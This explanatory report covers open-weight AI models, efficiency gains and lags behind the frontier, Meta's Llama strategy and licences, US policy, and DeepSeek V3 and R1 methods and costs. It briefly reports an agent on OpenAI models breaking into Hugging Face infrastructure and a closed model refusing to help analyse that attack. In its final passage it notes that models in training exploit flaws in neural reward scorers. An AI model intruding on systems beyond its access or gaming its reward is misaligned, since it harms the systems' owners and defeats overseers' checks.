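# The strategic value of open-weight AI models and the limits of efficiency gains, 2023 to 2026

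## What open weights are, and how an efficiency gain can be used up

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone may download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, code or images. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service.

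Meta, the American owner of Facebook, began giving away the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since done the same with theirs. The weights are expensive to produce, but a company or country that gives them away may gain reputation, influence over other developers, or some competitive edge. A laboratory that learns to train a model for a third of the usual cost also has an advantage, but its rivals can learn the method too, and it is not obvious how much of the advantage remains once they do.

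### What a release hands over

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on general-purpose AI, lists seven degrees of openness. In the two most closed, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo, or can use it only in an app. In the next two, customers can connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API), as with Anthropic's Claude 4, or can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. In the fifth, users can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. In the two most open, the developer also releases the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

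"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though companies and journalists often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To allow this, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Most models called open source don't meet this definition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that they are released as final weights, without the data or the source code.

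For a user, the main difference is control. The owner of a closed model sets the price, filters requests and can change or withdraw the model. Someone who holds a model's weights can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, keep confidential data in-house and use the same version indefinitely. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes a case at Hugging Face, the site where developers share most open models. An agent running on OpenAI models had broken into part of the site's infrastructure. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, which refused because the material triggered its safeguards. The company then used an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, running it on its own machines. Having the weights also allows a malicious user to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies after release.

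A rival gets something different again. From a closed model it can collect outputs and train on them, a practice that goes by the name of distillation, but the owner charges for the outputs and can cut the rival off. With the weights in hand, the rival can see the architecture, continue the training and, if the licence permits, sell the result. It can also distil in the original sense of the word, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes as training a smaller model on the full set of probabilities that the larger one assigns to its possible outputs. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the growth of the field.)

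A model's weights do not include the method used to train it. The developer keeps its choice of data, training code and failed experiments private unless it publishes them separately. A rival that wants to build the next model needs this information more than it needs the current model. A company can also publish its method without releasing the weights.

### Measuring a better method

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, in units of FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶. An efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance: if the old method takes nine units and the new one takes three, the gain is threefold. Effective compute is the product of the two,

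effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain,

where the gain counts from some older reference method. A laboratory with ten units and a threefold gain trains as well as a laboratory with thirty units and the old method.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

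Multiplying like this assumes that the gain is the same size for everyone, which may not be true. Some gains may be scale-dependent, growing or shrinking with the amount of compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tests this possibility. The formula can also mislead when applied to distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. Such a model reaches a high level with little compute, so its efficiency gain looks very large. But as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes, distillation does not carry a developer past the level of the best existing teacher, however large the calculated product.

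### Three meanings of "used up"

When people say that a laboratory's efficiency gain is used up, they may mean that rivals have adopted the method, so the inventor has lost its lead even though everyone, including the inventor, trains better models than before. They may instead mean that the method gave a one-time improvement and will give no more, whoever uses it. Or they may mean that a new kind of training improved models very fast while it was small and cheap, and now improves them more slowly. These claims need different evidence. How widely a method has spread, for example, doesn't show how much more improvement it can give.

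### When rivals adopt the method

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens when everyone benefits from cheaper training. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* operations at the going price of hardware, so *b* = f_h(*i*). The training algorithm turns those operations into performance, *p* = f_a(*b*). Together,

*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)).

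Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same investment *i* gives a higher performance *p* each year. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left.

The leftward movement of the curve is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less and more actors can afford it. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same shift also moves the curve upward, which is the performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. In an illustration from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability, a mid-sized company can do so one or two improvements later, and eventually an individual can. By then the large investor has moved on to models that neither of the others can train.

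The model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that all actors get the improvements equally, and that nobody uses an AI model somebody else trained. Pilz and colleagues later relax these assumptions. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than the rest, which widens their lead, and have kept methods to themselves. Open weights make the third assumption false, since a company that could never pay for a frontier training run (one that produces a model at the highest level of capability yet reached) can download the result of one. These adjustments have conflicting effects, and Heim and Pilz concede in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the future course of competition between developers is "far from clear".

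In a hypothetical example, laboratory A has 100 units of training compute and laboratory B has 10. The gap is realistic, since Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. B discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient, and A later adopts it.

| Stage | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Ratio | B's lag |
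|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old method | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 11 months |
| Only B has the new method | 100 | 30 | 3.3 to 1 | 6 months |
| Both have the new method | 300 | 30 | 10 to 1 | 11 months |

The lag in the last column depends on how fast the frontier moves. Suppose that frontier effective compute grows twelvefold a year, with training compute growing fourfold and efficiency improving threefold. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) gives the fourfold figure, and the threefold figure is an older and rather cautious estimate. The lag in months is then 12 × log(ratio) / log(12), so a ratio of ten gives 11.1 months and a ratio of 3.3 gives 5.8. B's discovery therefore cut its lag by about five months, but that gain lasts only until A adopts the method. B and its customers still keep a better model than they would have had without the discovery.

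The measured lag takes time to return to eleven months. A passed the 30-unit mark about six months before it adopted the method, and nothing A does later changes that date, so B still looks six months behind for roughly the next six months. The lag grows only as B works through the range from 100 to 300, which A crossed in one jump, and it reaches eleven months nearly a year after the adoption. Anyone who measures lags by matching comparable models will therefore be late to see the effect of copying.

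The twelvefold assumption combines growth in training compute with growth in efficiency, and the efficiency term is much less certain. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that compute growth would slow to about 3.5-fold a year, which would barely change the lags. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put compute growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which shortens the lag to about ten months, or five while B has the method to itself. For efficiency, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Fivefold compute growth and tenfold efficiency growth multiply to fiftyfold, which cuts the lag for the same ten-to-one ratio to seven months, or under four while B has the method to itself. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match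 a level another model has already reached falls even faster, by 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That estimate covers only the access effect, which may well be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can imitate.

Real lags are shorter than those in the table. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. A four-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 2.3 to one if growth is twelvefold a year, and 3.7 to one if it is fiftyfold. If open-weight developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, then better methods, distillation, or benchmark scores that overstate their models' abilities are making up part of the difference.

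Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected rivals to absorb any such gain quickly. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had knocked about 17% off the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Companies spend the savings on training smarter models, and Amodei predicted that American and Chinese laboratories would soon use DeepSeek's methods in training runs costing billions of dollars. Amodei leads a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had a motive to play DeepSeek down. His motive does not affect the results in the table, but the table does not show how long the middle row lasts.

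### One step, or a curve that flattens

A method can also stop yielding gains regardless of what rivals do. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that this is true of a large class of engineering work, such as keeping chips busy, splitting a training run across more of them, and storing numbers in fewer bits. Byrnes guesses that such work could speed up a careless first implementation 20-fold, and that many months later perhaps a threefold improvement remains to be found. The gains then end, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. This kind of work therefore cannot keep producing a tenfold gain every two years.

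Amodei guessed that overall efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, does not believe that total and attributes it partly to counting hardware improvements twice. The two largely agree about the gain from any single method, but each method multiplies efficiency only once, and fourfold annual growth requires a new doubling every six months. They disagree about how many such gains the field has found. Either way, for B in the example, one threefold discovery is no evidence that another is coming.

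Reinforcement learning is the main example of a new kind of training that produces rapid gains at first. A model tries to solve problems, and the developer adjusts it towards the answers that score well. From 2024 companies used this method to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *How well does RL scale* estimates that the first round added only around 1% to training costs, although the models then had to write about thirty times as much text per answer to get most of the benefit. Amodei thought that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for "huge gains", and described a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models because none had yet scaled up this training very far.

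Budgets are one limit on how fast reasoning training can grow. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, the company's first full reasoning model, which came out four months earlier. Three such jumps a year would be a thousandfold increase, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training takes up a large share of the total, it can grow no faster than the total does. Epoch AI expected this to happen perhaps within a year.

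The method has limits of its own as well. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted results to an S-shaped curve,

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the share of problems that the model solves at the start and C is the compute spent so far. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of compute at which half of the improvement has arrived, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Early results predicted the rest of the curve well, even in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Different methods had different ceilings, but many popular refinements mainly changed B and left A about where it was. A laboratory that copies one of those refinements gets up the curve for less money and finds the top at much the same height.

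A model that has stopped improving can improve again when it is trained on new problems. *RLVE* (2025) took a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours in a new set of automatically generated problem environments raised it by 3.37 points. The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, this model had stopped improving because of its problem set rather than the training method, and the two causes are easy to confuse from the outside.

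### What would make a gain last

B can stay at 100 to 30 only if A fails to get the method or B keeps finding new ones. Suppose B's methods improve threefold a year, and A copies each one six months after B starts using it but finds nothing that B lacks. B's methods are then always half a year ahead, a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If A copies them in three months, the factor is about 1.3. To keep a threefold lead when A copies in six months, B would have to improve its methods ninefold a year.

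Copying a new method takes months. Epoch AI estimates that even a laboratory that understood the method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. When Google DeepMind withheld the details of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program within seven months, though it scored 80.3 compared with the original's 90.2. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1.

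Secrecy lengthens the delay before competitors can use a new method, and the leading companies have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with how little it disclosed about building GPT-4 in 2023. They say methods now spread through leaks, independent discovery and researchers who change employers. A laboratory that publishes its weights with a full technical paper lets its richest competitors start work on the method immediately, so any gain it makes from openness has to come from something other than exclusive use of the method.

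B would also keep what it gained if the method helped B more than A. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports small-scale experiments that separate two kinds of improvement. The improvements that do not depend on scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while those that do made small models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. A small laboratory can therefore make real progress on limited hardware, and the paper concludes that restrictions on chips cannot stop all of it. But if a gain works equally well at every scale, A can use it too, and the ratio returns to ten to one. B needs a gain that shrinks as compute grows, or one that A cannot use.

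Distillation comes closest, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. A can weaken the effect by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers, and B does not overtake A by imitating A's models. With distillation alone, B might stay a few months behind A for years.

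Some tasks have a performance ceiling, and the ratio stops mattering once models reach it. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a tenfold advantage in compute adds nothing. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up on such tasks. If A's and B's models both do a customer's work perfectly well, the customer can choose on price or on whether the weights are available to download. A may still keep the customer for reasons other than performance. Google, for example, was already building its Bard chatbot into its search engine and office software in 2023.

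## 2023 to 2024: why companies began to give model weights away

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama language model to academics who applied for them, under a licence that SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* lists as research-only. About a week later someone posted the weights online, and hobbyists were soon running Llama on their own laptops. On Meta's earnings call that July, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that adoption of the research version had far exceeded his expectations and had "really spurred us to go do Llama 2".

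Llama 2 came out the same month, free for most commercial uses. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes the 70-billion-parameter version as the first open model to approach the frontier. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, began publishing the weights of its Qwen models in August. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, published Mistral 7B in September and the larger Mixtral 8x7B in December. Within a year of the leak, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had all adopted open release as a business strategy.

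### How a free model can pay

A company can profit from a free product by selling something that people use with it. Alibaba rents out computers, so a company that downloads Qwen may pay Alibaba for the machines to run it. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, and in June 2024 it published the weights of a large one, Nemotron-4 340B. Meta sells advertising, which brought in $38.7 billion of its $40.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2023, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). Cheap models help Meta build features that keep people in its apps. A free model also limits what OpenAI or Google can charge for a similar one.

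This works only if the free model is good enough to replace the paid one, and if the company that trained it collects the extra spending. A business that runs Alibaba's Qwen on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon. Closed models did get cheaper in this period, but it is unclear how much Llama contributed, because they were also competing with each other and becoming cheaper to run. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 76% less per output token than at its launch in February. Mistral, which had no advertising, cloud or chip business to support it, gave away its smaller models and sold access to bigger ones. When it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, the free licence excluded commercial use.

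*The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), a study of activity on Hugging Face, cites critics who point out that open models leave the markets for chips and cloud computing as concentrated as before. This is unsurprising if companies give models away partly to sell chips and cloud computing.

Zuckerberg also wanted Llama to become a standard, as Meta's server designs had. Meta had published those designs through its Open Compute Project, other companies adopted them, and suppliers built the hardware in larger volumes at lower prices. Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that this had saved Meta billions of dollars. If developers built their tools around Llama, Meta could add the best of them to its own products with little extra work. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) calls this approach "controlled openness", in which a leading firm releases a model under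 some conditions to promote its standard and create a broad market.

A standard helps its owner most when it is hard to leave, and a downloaded model is much easier to replace than a data centre full of servers. Rivals can also adopt the standard. By early 2024 leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar ability, as the think tank Center for a New American Security told the US government. Tools written for Llama's architecture could run those models too, without benefiting Meta.

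For Mark Zuckerberg, the easiest benefit to quantify was free improvements from outsiders. After Meta released the first Llama, volunteers got it running on much weaker hardware, partly through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Zuckerberg said on a podcast that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so a 10% saving would be worth billions.

But Meta's rivals can use the same techniques, so Meta saves money without gaining an advantage over them. Meta would also have received much of this benefit if someone else had released a model instead, since a quantization method that volunteers develop on a Mistral model usually works on Llama too. Meta's own release therefore accounts only for the savings from techniques that outsiders would not have found otherwise.

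Developers who release their model weights also have less user data with which to improve their models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes academics who note that developers of open models generally cannot see how people use them. The owner of a closed model can study its users' conversations and train on them. Meta was better placed than most open developers because it could put Llama into an assistant inside its own apps and learn from how people used it. A start-up whose customers all ran its model on their own machines would learn very little from their use of it.

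Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 and February 2024 that open release helped with recruiting, because the best researchers want to work on things that everyone uses. Open release also makes those researchers well known to other employers and investors. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-written the first Llama paper. Release helps a company recruit only if it attracts more talent than it advertises to competitors, and nobody published figures on that.

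*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists reputation alongside the likely economic and strategic benefits of open release, though it also describes "openwashing", in which a company advertises itself as open while keeping proprietary practices. Meta also benefited from good standing with governments. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old Llama model. Within days, according to TIME, Meta offered Llama to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and argued that American leadership in open-source AI was crucial for global security.

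### Zuckerberg's case, and what release costs Meta

Zuckerberg made the fullest case for open release in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay he published in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced proprietary versions of Unix. He wrote that developers want the control that comes with having the weights, and that they could run the new Llama for about half the price of GPT-4o. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

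Zuckerberg also gave a defensive reason in the essay. Apple controls what Meta may offer on iPhones, and he did not want an AI company to have the same power over Meta. Meta could have prevented that by training its own model and keeping the weights private, but he argued that it loses little by releasing them. Competition is so intense that publishing any one model gives away no great advantage, and "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

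Meta's accounts support the second claim. Advertising made up over 96% of its revenue, and on the July 2023 call the finance chief, Susan Li, ruled out a separate line of revenue from Llama. But Meta did intend to earn something from access. Zuckerberg said on the same call that cloud companies reselling Llama should give Meta part of the revenue, and by April 2024 Meta had deals with most of the large ones. In March 2025, The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* reported that a court filing had confirmed Meta takes a percentage from companies that host the model. These payments qualify Zuckerberg's statement but do not refute it, since Meta still earned nearly all its money elsewhere.

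The more important loss for Meta is exclusive use of the model. Meta needed models for its own products and would have paid for the training anyway, so the training bill is not a cost of release. The value of exclusivity depends on how good the model is compared with others. If four other companies have something equally good, exclusivity is worth almost nothing. But the same essay predicted that future Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry. A company that releases the best model in the world gives its competitors something they cannot get elsewhere, so the argument that Meta loses little by releasing its models gets weaker as those models improve relative to others.

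Zuckerberg had conceded a similar point three months earlier. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether he would release a model that had cost $10 billion, he answered, "As long as it's helping us". He added that the decision would be trickier if the model became more of the product itself, because Meta would be "commoditizing" itself by releasing it.

Training was becoming more expensive, which makes exclusivity more valuable because fewer companies can match the resulting models. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that the compute used to train leading language models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that Meta would have the equivalent of 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year. A company cannot take back a model it has released, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) stresses, but it can stop releasing new ones at any time. Zuckerberg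 had told investors in 2023 that Meta had deliberately not promised to open everything in future, and from 2025 it held more back.

### What the licences kept back

Meta dealt with part of the risk through its licences. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company needed special permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release, and Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a way to lock out rivals such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The clause also covered the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which gave Meta leverage to ask them for a share of revenue. It was aimed at companies that were already very large, because a start-up that passed 700 million users after the release could keep using the model.

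Another term prohibited customers from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which formally ruled out distillation into a competitor's model. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of any published models trained this way to begin with "Llama", which gave Meta free advertising.

Meta's licence terms lost it some of the goodwill it was seeking. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed wider access but objected to the name "open source", since the licence excluded the largest companies and prohibited uses such as critical infrastructure. A year later, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it complained that newer versions also shut out people in the European Union. Meta had placed that restriction on the Llama 3.2 models that handle images. Meta responded to the general criticism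 by saying that there is no single definition of open-source AI.

Licences mainly restrain companies that have lawyers and something to lose. Meta's usage policy banned military applications, but researchers linked to the Chinese army used Llama for one. The clause requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence was probably more effective, because the few companies it covered were visible and easy to sue.

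### The US government's review

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. It advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found the evidence insufficient to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government track several indicators, including how long open models take to match the capabilities of closed ones.

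NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* notes that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A rival state could therefore download one, skip the cost of training, and spend the money on products or talent. Its engineers could learn from the architecture, and its army could run the model on its own machines, where the American developer could not see how it was used. This would weaken US controls on chip exports, since a country that can download a strong model needs fewer chips to train one.

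The benefits depend on the same savings. If American models are free, other countries may not build their own industry, and they may rely less on models from countries that the US government distrusts. The United States would then have more influence over technical standards and norms. NTIA also expected closer ties with allies that support open models, and named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland.

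A free download saves money for both Poland and China, and the developer cannot offer it to only one of them. Whether this favours the United States depends on how much each country would have achieved without American models, and NTIA acknowledged that the size of this effect was unknown. Restrictions by one country would also achieve little if others released equally good models, but this was a secondary point in mid-2024 because NTIA's analysis assumed that the best open models were American.

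### The gap at the end of 2024

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated the indicator that NTIA wanted the government to track. After analysing hundreds of models released since 2018, it put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. According to TIME, Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* later found a similar lag on WeirdML, a test of difficult programming tasks, where open models took over a year to reach GPT-4's level.

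Other observers thought the gap had almost closed. According to Fortune, that year's *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, found Llama 3.1 405B level with GPT-4o on some tests, and GPT-4o was only two months older. A lag of 16 months is compatible with a small difference in quality if closed models improved slowly in the year after GPT-4, because an open model that matched an older closed model would then also be close to the newest one. Estimates of the lag also depend on the method used, and Epoch AI later calculated an average of three months on its benchmark index. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, moved the frontier again and was clearly better at reasoning than any open model at the time.

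Meta had the strongest reputation among developers of open models and the largest well-known open model, but its lead was not wide. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral Large 2 scored 128.5, less than two points below Grok-2, a closed model that xAI released a few weeks later and trained with about 40% more compute. Alibaba's models were reportedly competitive with American ones, and most of the Qwen2.5 series, from September 2024, had a standard open-source licence with none of Meta's restrictions. Most observers still expected the next advance to come from Meta. TIME reported that the company was widely expected to publish the weights of Llama 4, which could further narrow the gap between open and closed models.

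## December 2024 to January 2025: DeepSeek V3 and R1

The next advance in open models came from China, before Meta released Llama 4. In late December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of its V3 model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, under the MIT licence, which has none of the restrictions in Meta's Llama licence. A week later Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

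DeepSeek also published long technical accounts of both models. Outsiders could check its figures, and rivals could copy its methods.

### Using a fraction of the network

V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers are split into small sub-networks called experts. It sends each token (a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word) through only a few experts in each of those layers, whereas an ordinary language model passes every token through all of its parameters.

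*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a model with 61 layers, 58 of which each contain 256 selectable experts and one expert that every token uses. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the selectable experts account for 44 million × 256 × 58, or about 654 billion, of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses eight selectable experts per layer, or about 20 billion parameters across the 58 layers. The parts of the model that every token uses bring the total to 37 billion parameters per token.

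Each layer scores every expert for the token and chooses the eight with the highest scores. Without correction, training tends to send tokens to the same few experts, which wastes the rest and overloads the chips that hold the popular ones. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects which experts process a token, but not how much their output counts.

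Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training V3 on the same text with all 671 billion parameters active would have taken 18 times as much compute. But a model that used all its parameters on every token would also have performed better, so the efficiency gain was less than 18-fold. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters, is a fairer comparison. Meta trained it with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI judges that V3 matched or beat it with roughly a tenth of the compute.

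Mixtures of experts save arithmetic but require chips to send each other a lot of data. Each token's internal representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other chips. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that this comes to about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole training run, which would occupy the network between DeepSeek's servers for eleven days. The results also have to be sent back, and the correction phase repeats both transfers, so by his estimate communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days the run lasted.

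DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It also scheduled the chips to process one batch of text while sending another, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. Erdil estimated that the chips still reached only about 23% of their theoretical speed, and he thought the puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

### Smaller numbers

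DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit, and one very large number in a group pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek gave each strip of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale, so an outlier affects only the other numbers in the same strip or block.

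Nvidia's H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision while adding up 8-bit products. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total into more precise storage after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept sensitive operations, such as attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

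This is the kind of one-time gain that Byrnes described: from 8 bits, only three more halvings are possible.

### Compressing the model's memory

When a language model generates text, it uses information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and V3 has 128 in each layer. For every earlier token, each head needs a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recalculating them for each new token. In the standard design, with 128 numbers per key and per value, the keys and values for one token would take up 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers in every layer.

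DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version instead. It multiplies the token's internal representation *h* by a matrix that shrinks it to a vector *c* of 512 numbers, and it recovers the keys *k* and values *v* for all 128 heads from *c*:

*c* = W_D *h*,  *k* = W_K *c*,  *v* = W_V *c*.

The model learns the three matrices in training. It stores *c* plus 64 numbers that record the token's position, 576 in all, which is 1/57 as many as in the standard design. At two bytes per number, the memory needed for a 100,000-token document falls from about 400 gigabytes to about 7.

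Many rivals had already moved away from the standard design. One common alternative is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. This saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. DeepSeek's own tests found that MLA performed better, though Erdil was unsure how far to trust them. MLA also takes more arithmetic. Once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, attention requires as much calculation as the rest of the network in V3, whereas Llama 3 70B reaches that point at about 50,000. DeepSeek adopted MLA mainly to make V3 cheaper to run, which should also help with reinforcement learning, where a model writes millions of answers.

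### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 GPU-hours, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek estimated the cost by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, and later used the same method for R1.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
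| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: first reasoning model (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The technical report states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. These usually cost more than the final run. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies it could examine, including MiniMax and Z.ai. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips worth around $1 billion. If the chip count is right, V3's training run used about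 4% of the company's chips.

DeepSeek V3 may also have benefited from OpenAI's work by learning indirectly from its models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not include such text deliberately.

Some people in Silicon Valley suspected that DeepSeek was hiding the true cost of the training run itself. Erdil found no evidence of this and judged the reported GPU hours to be, if anything, high for a model with V3's design and amount of training data. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* describes the company as vindicated, since R1 later became the first large language model to pass peer review.

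The $5.6 million is therefore a plausible cost for a rival to repeat V3's training run if it already knows the method. Developing a successor to V3 would require a far larger budget.

### How DeepSeek taught V3 to reason

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the first version of the reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. The training used problems whose answers a program could check, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score these answers, because a model in training tends to exploit flaws in that network's scoring.

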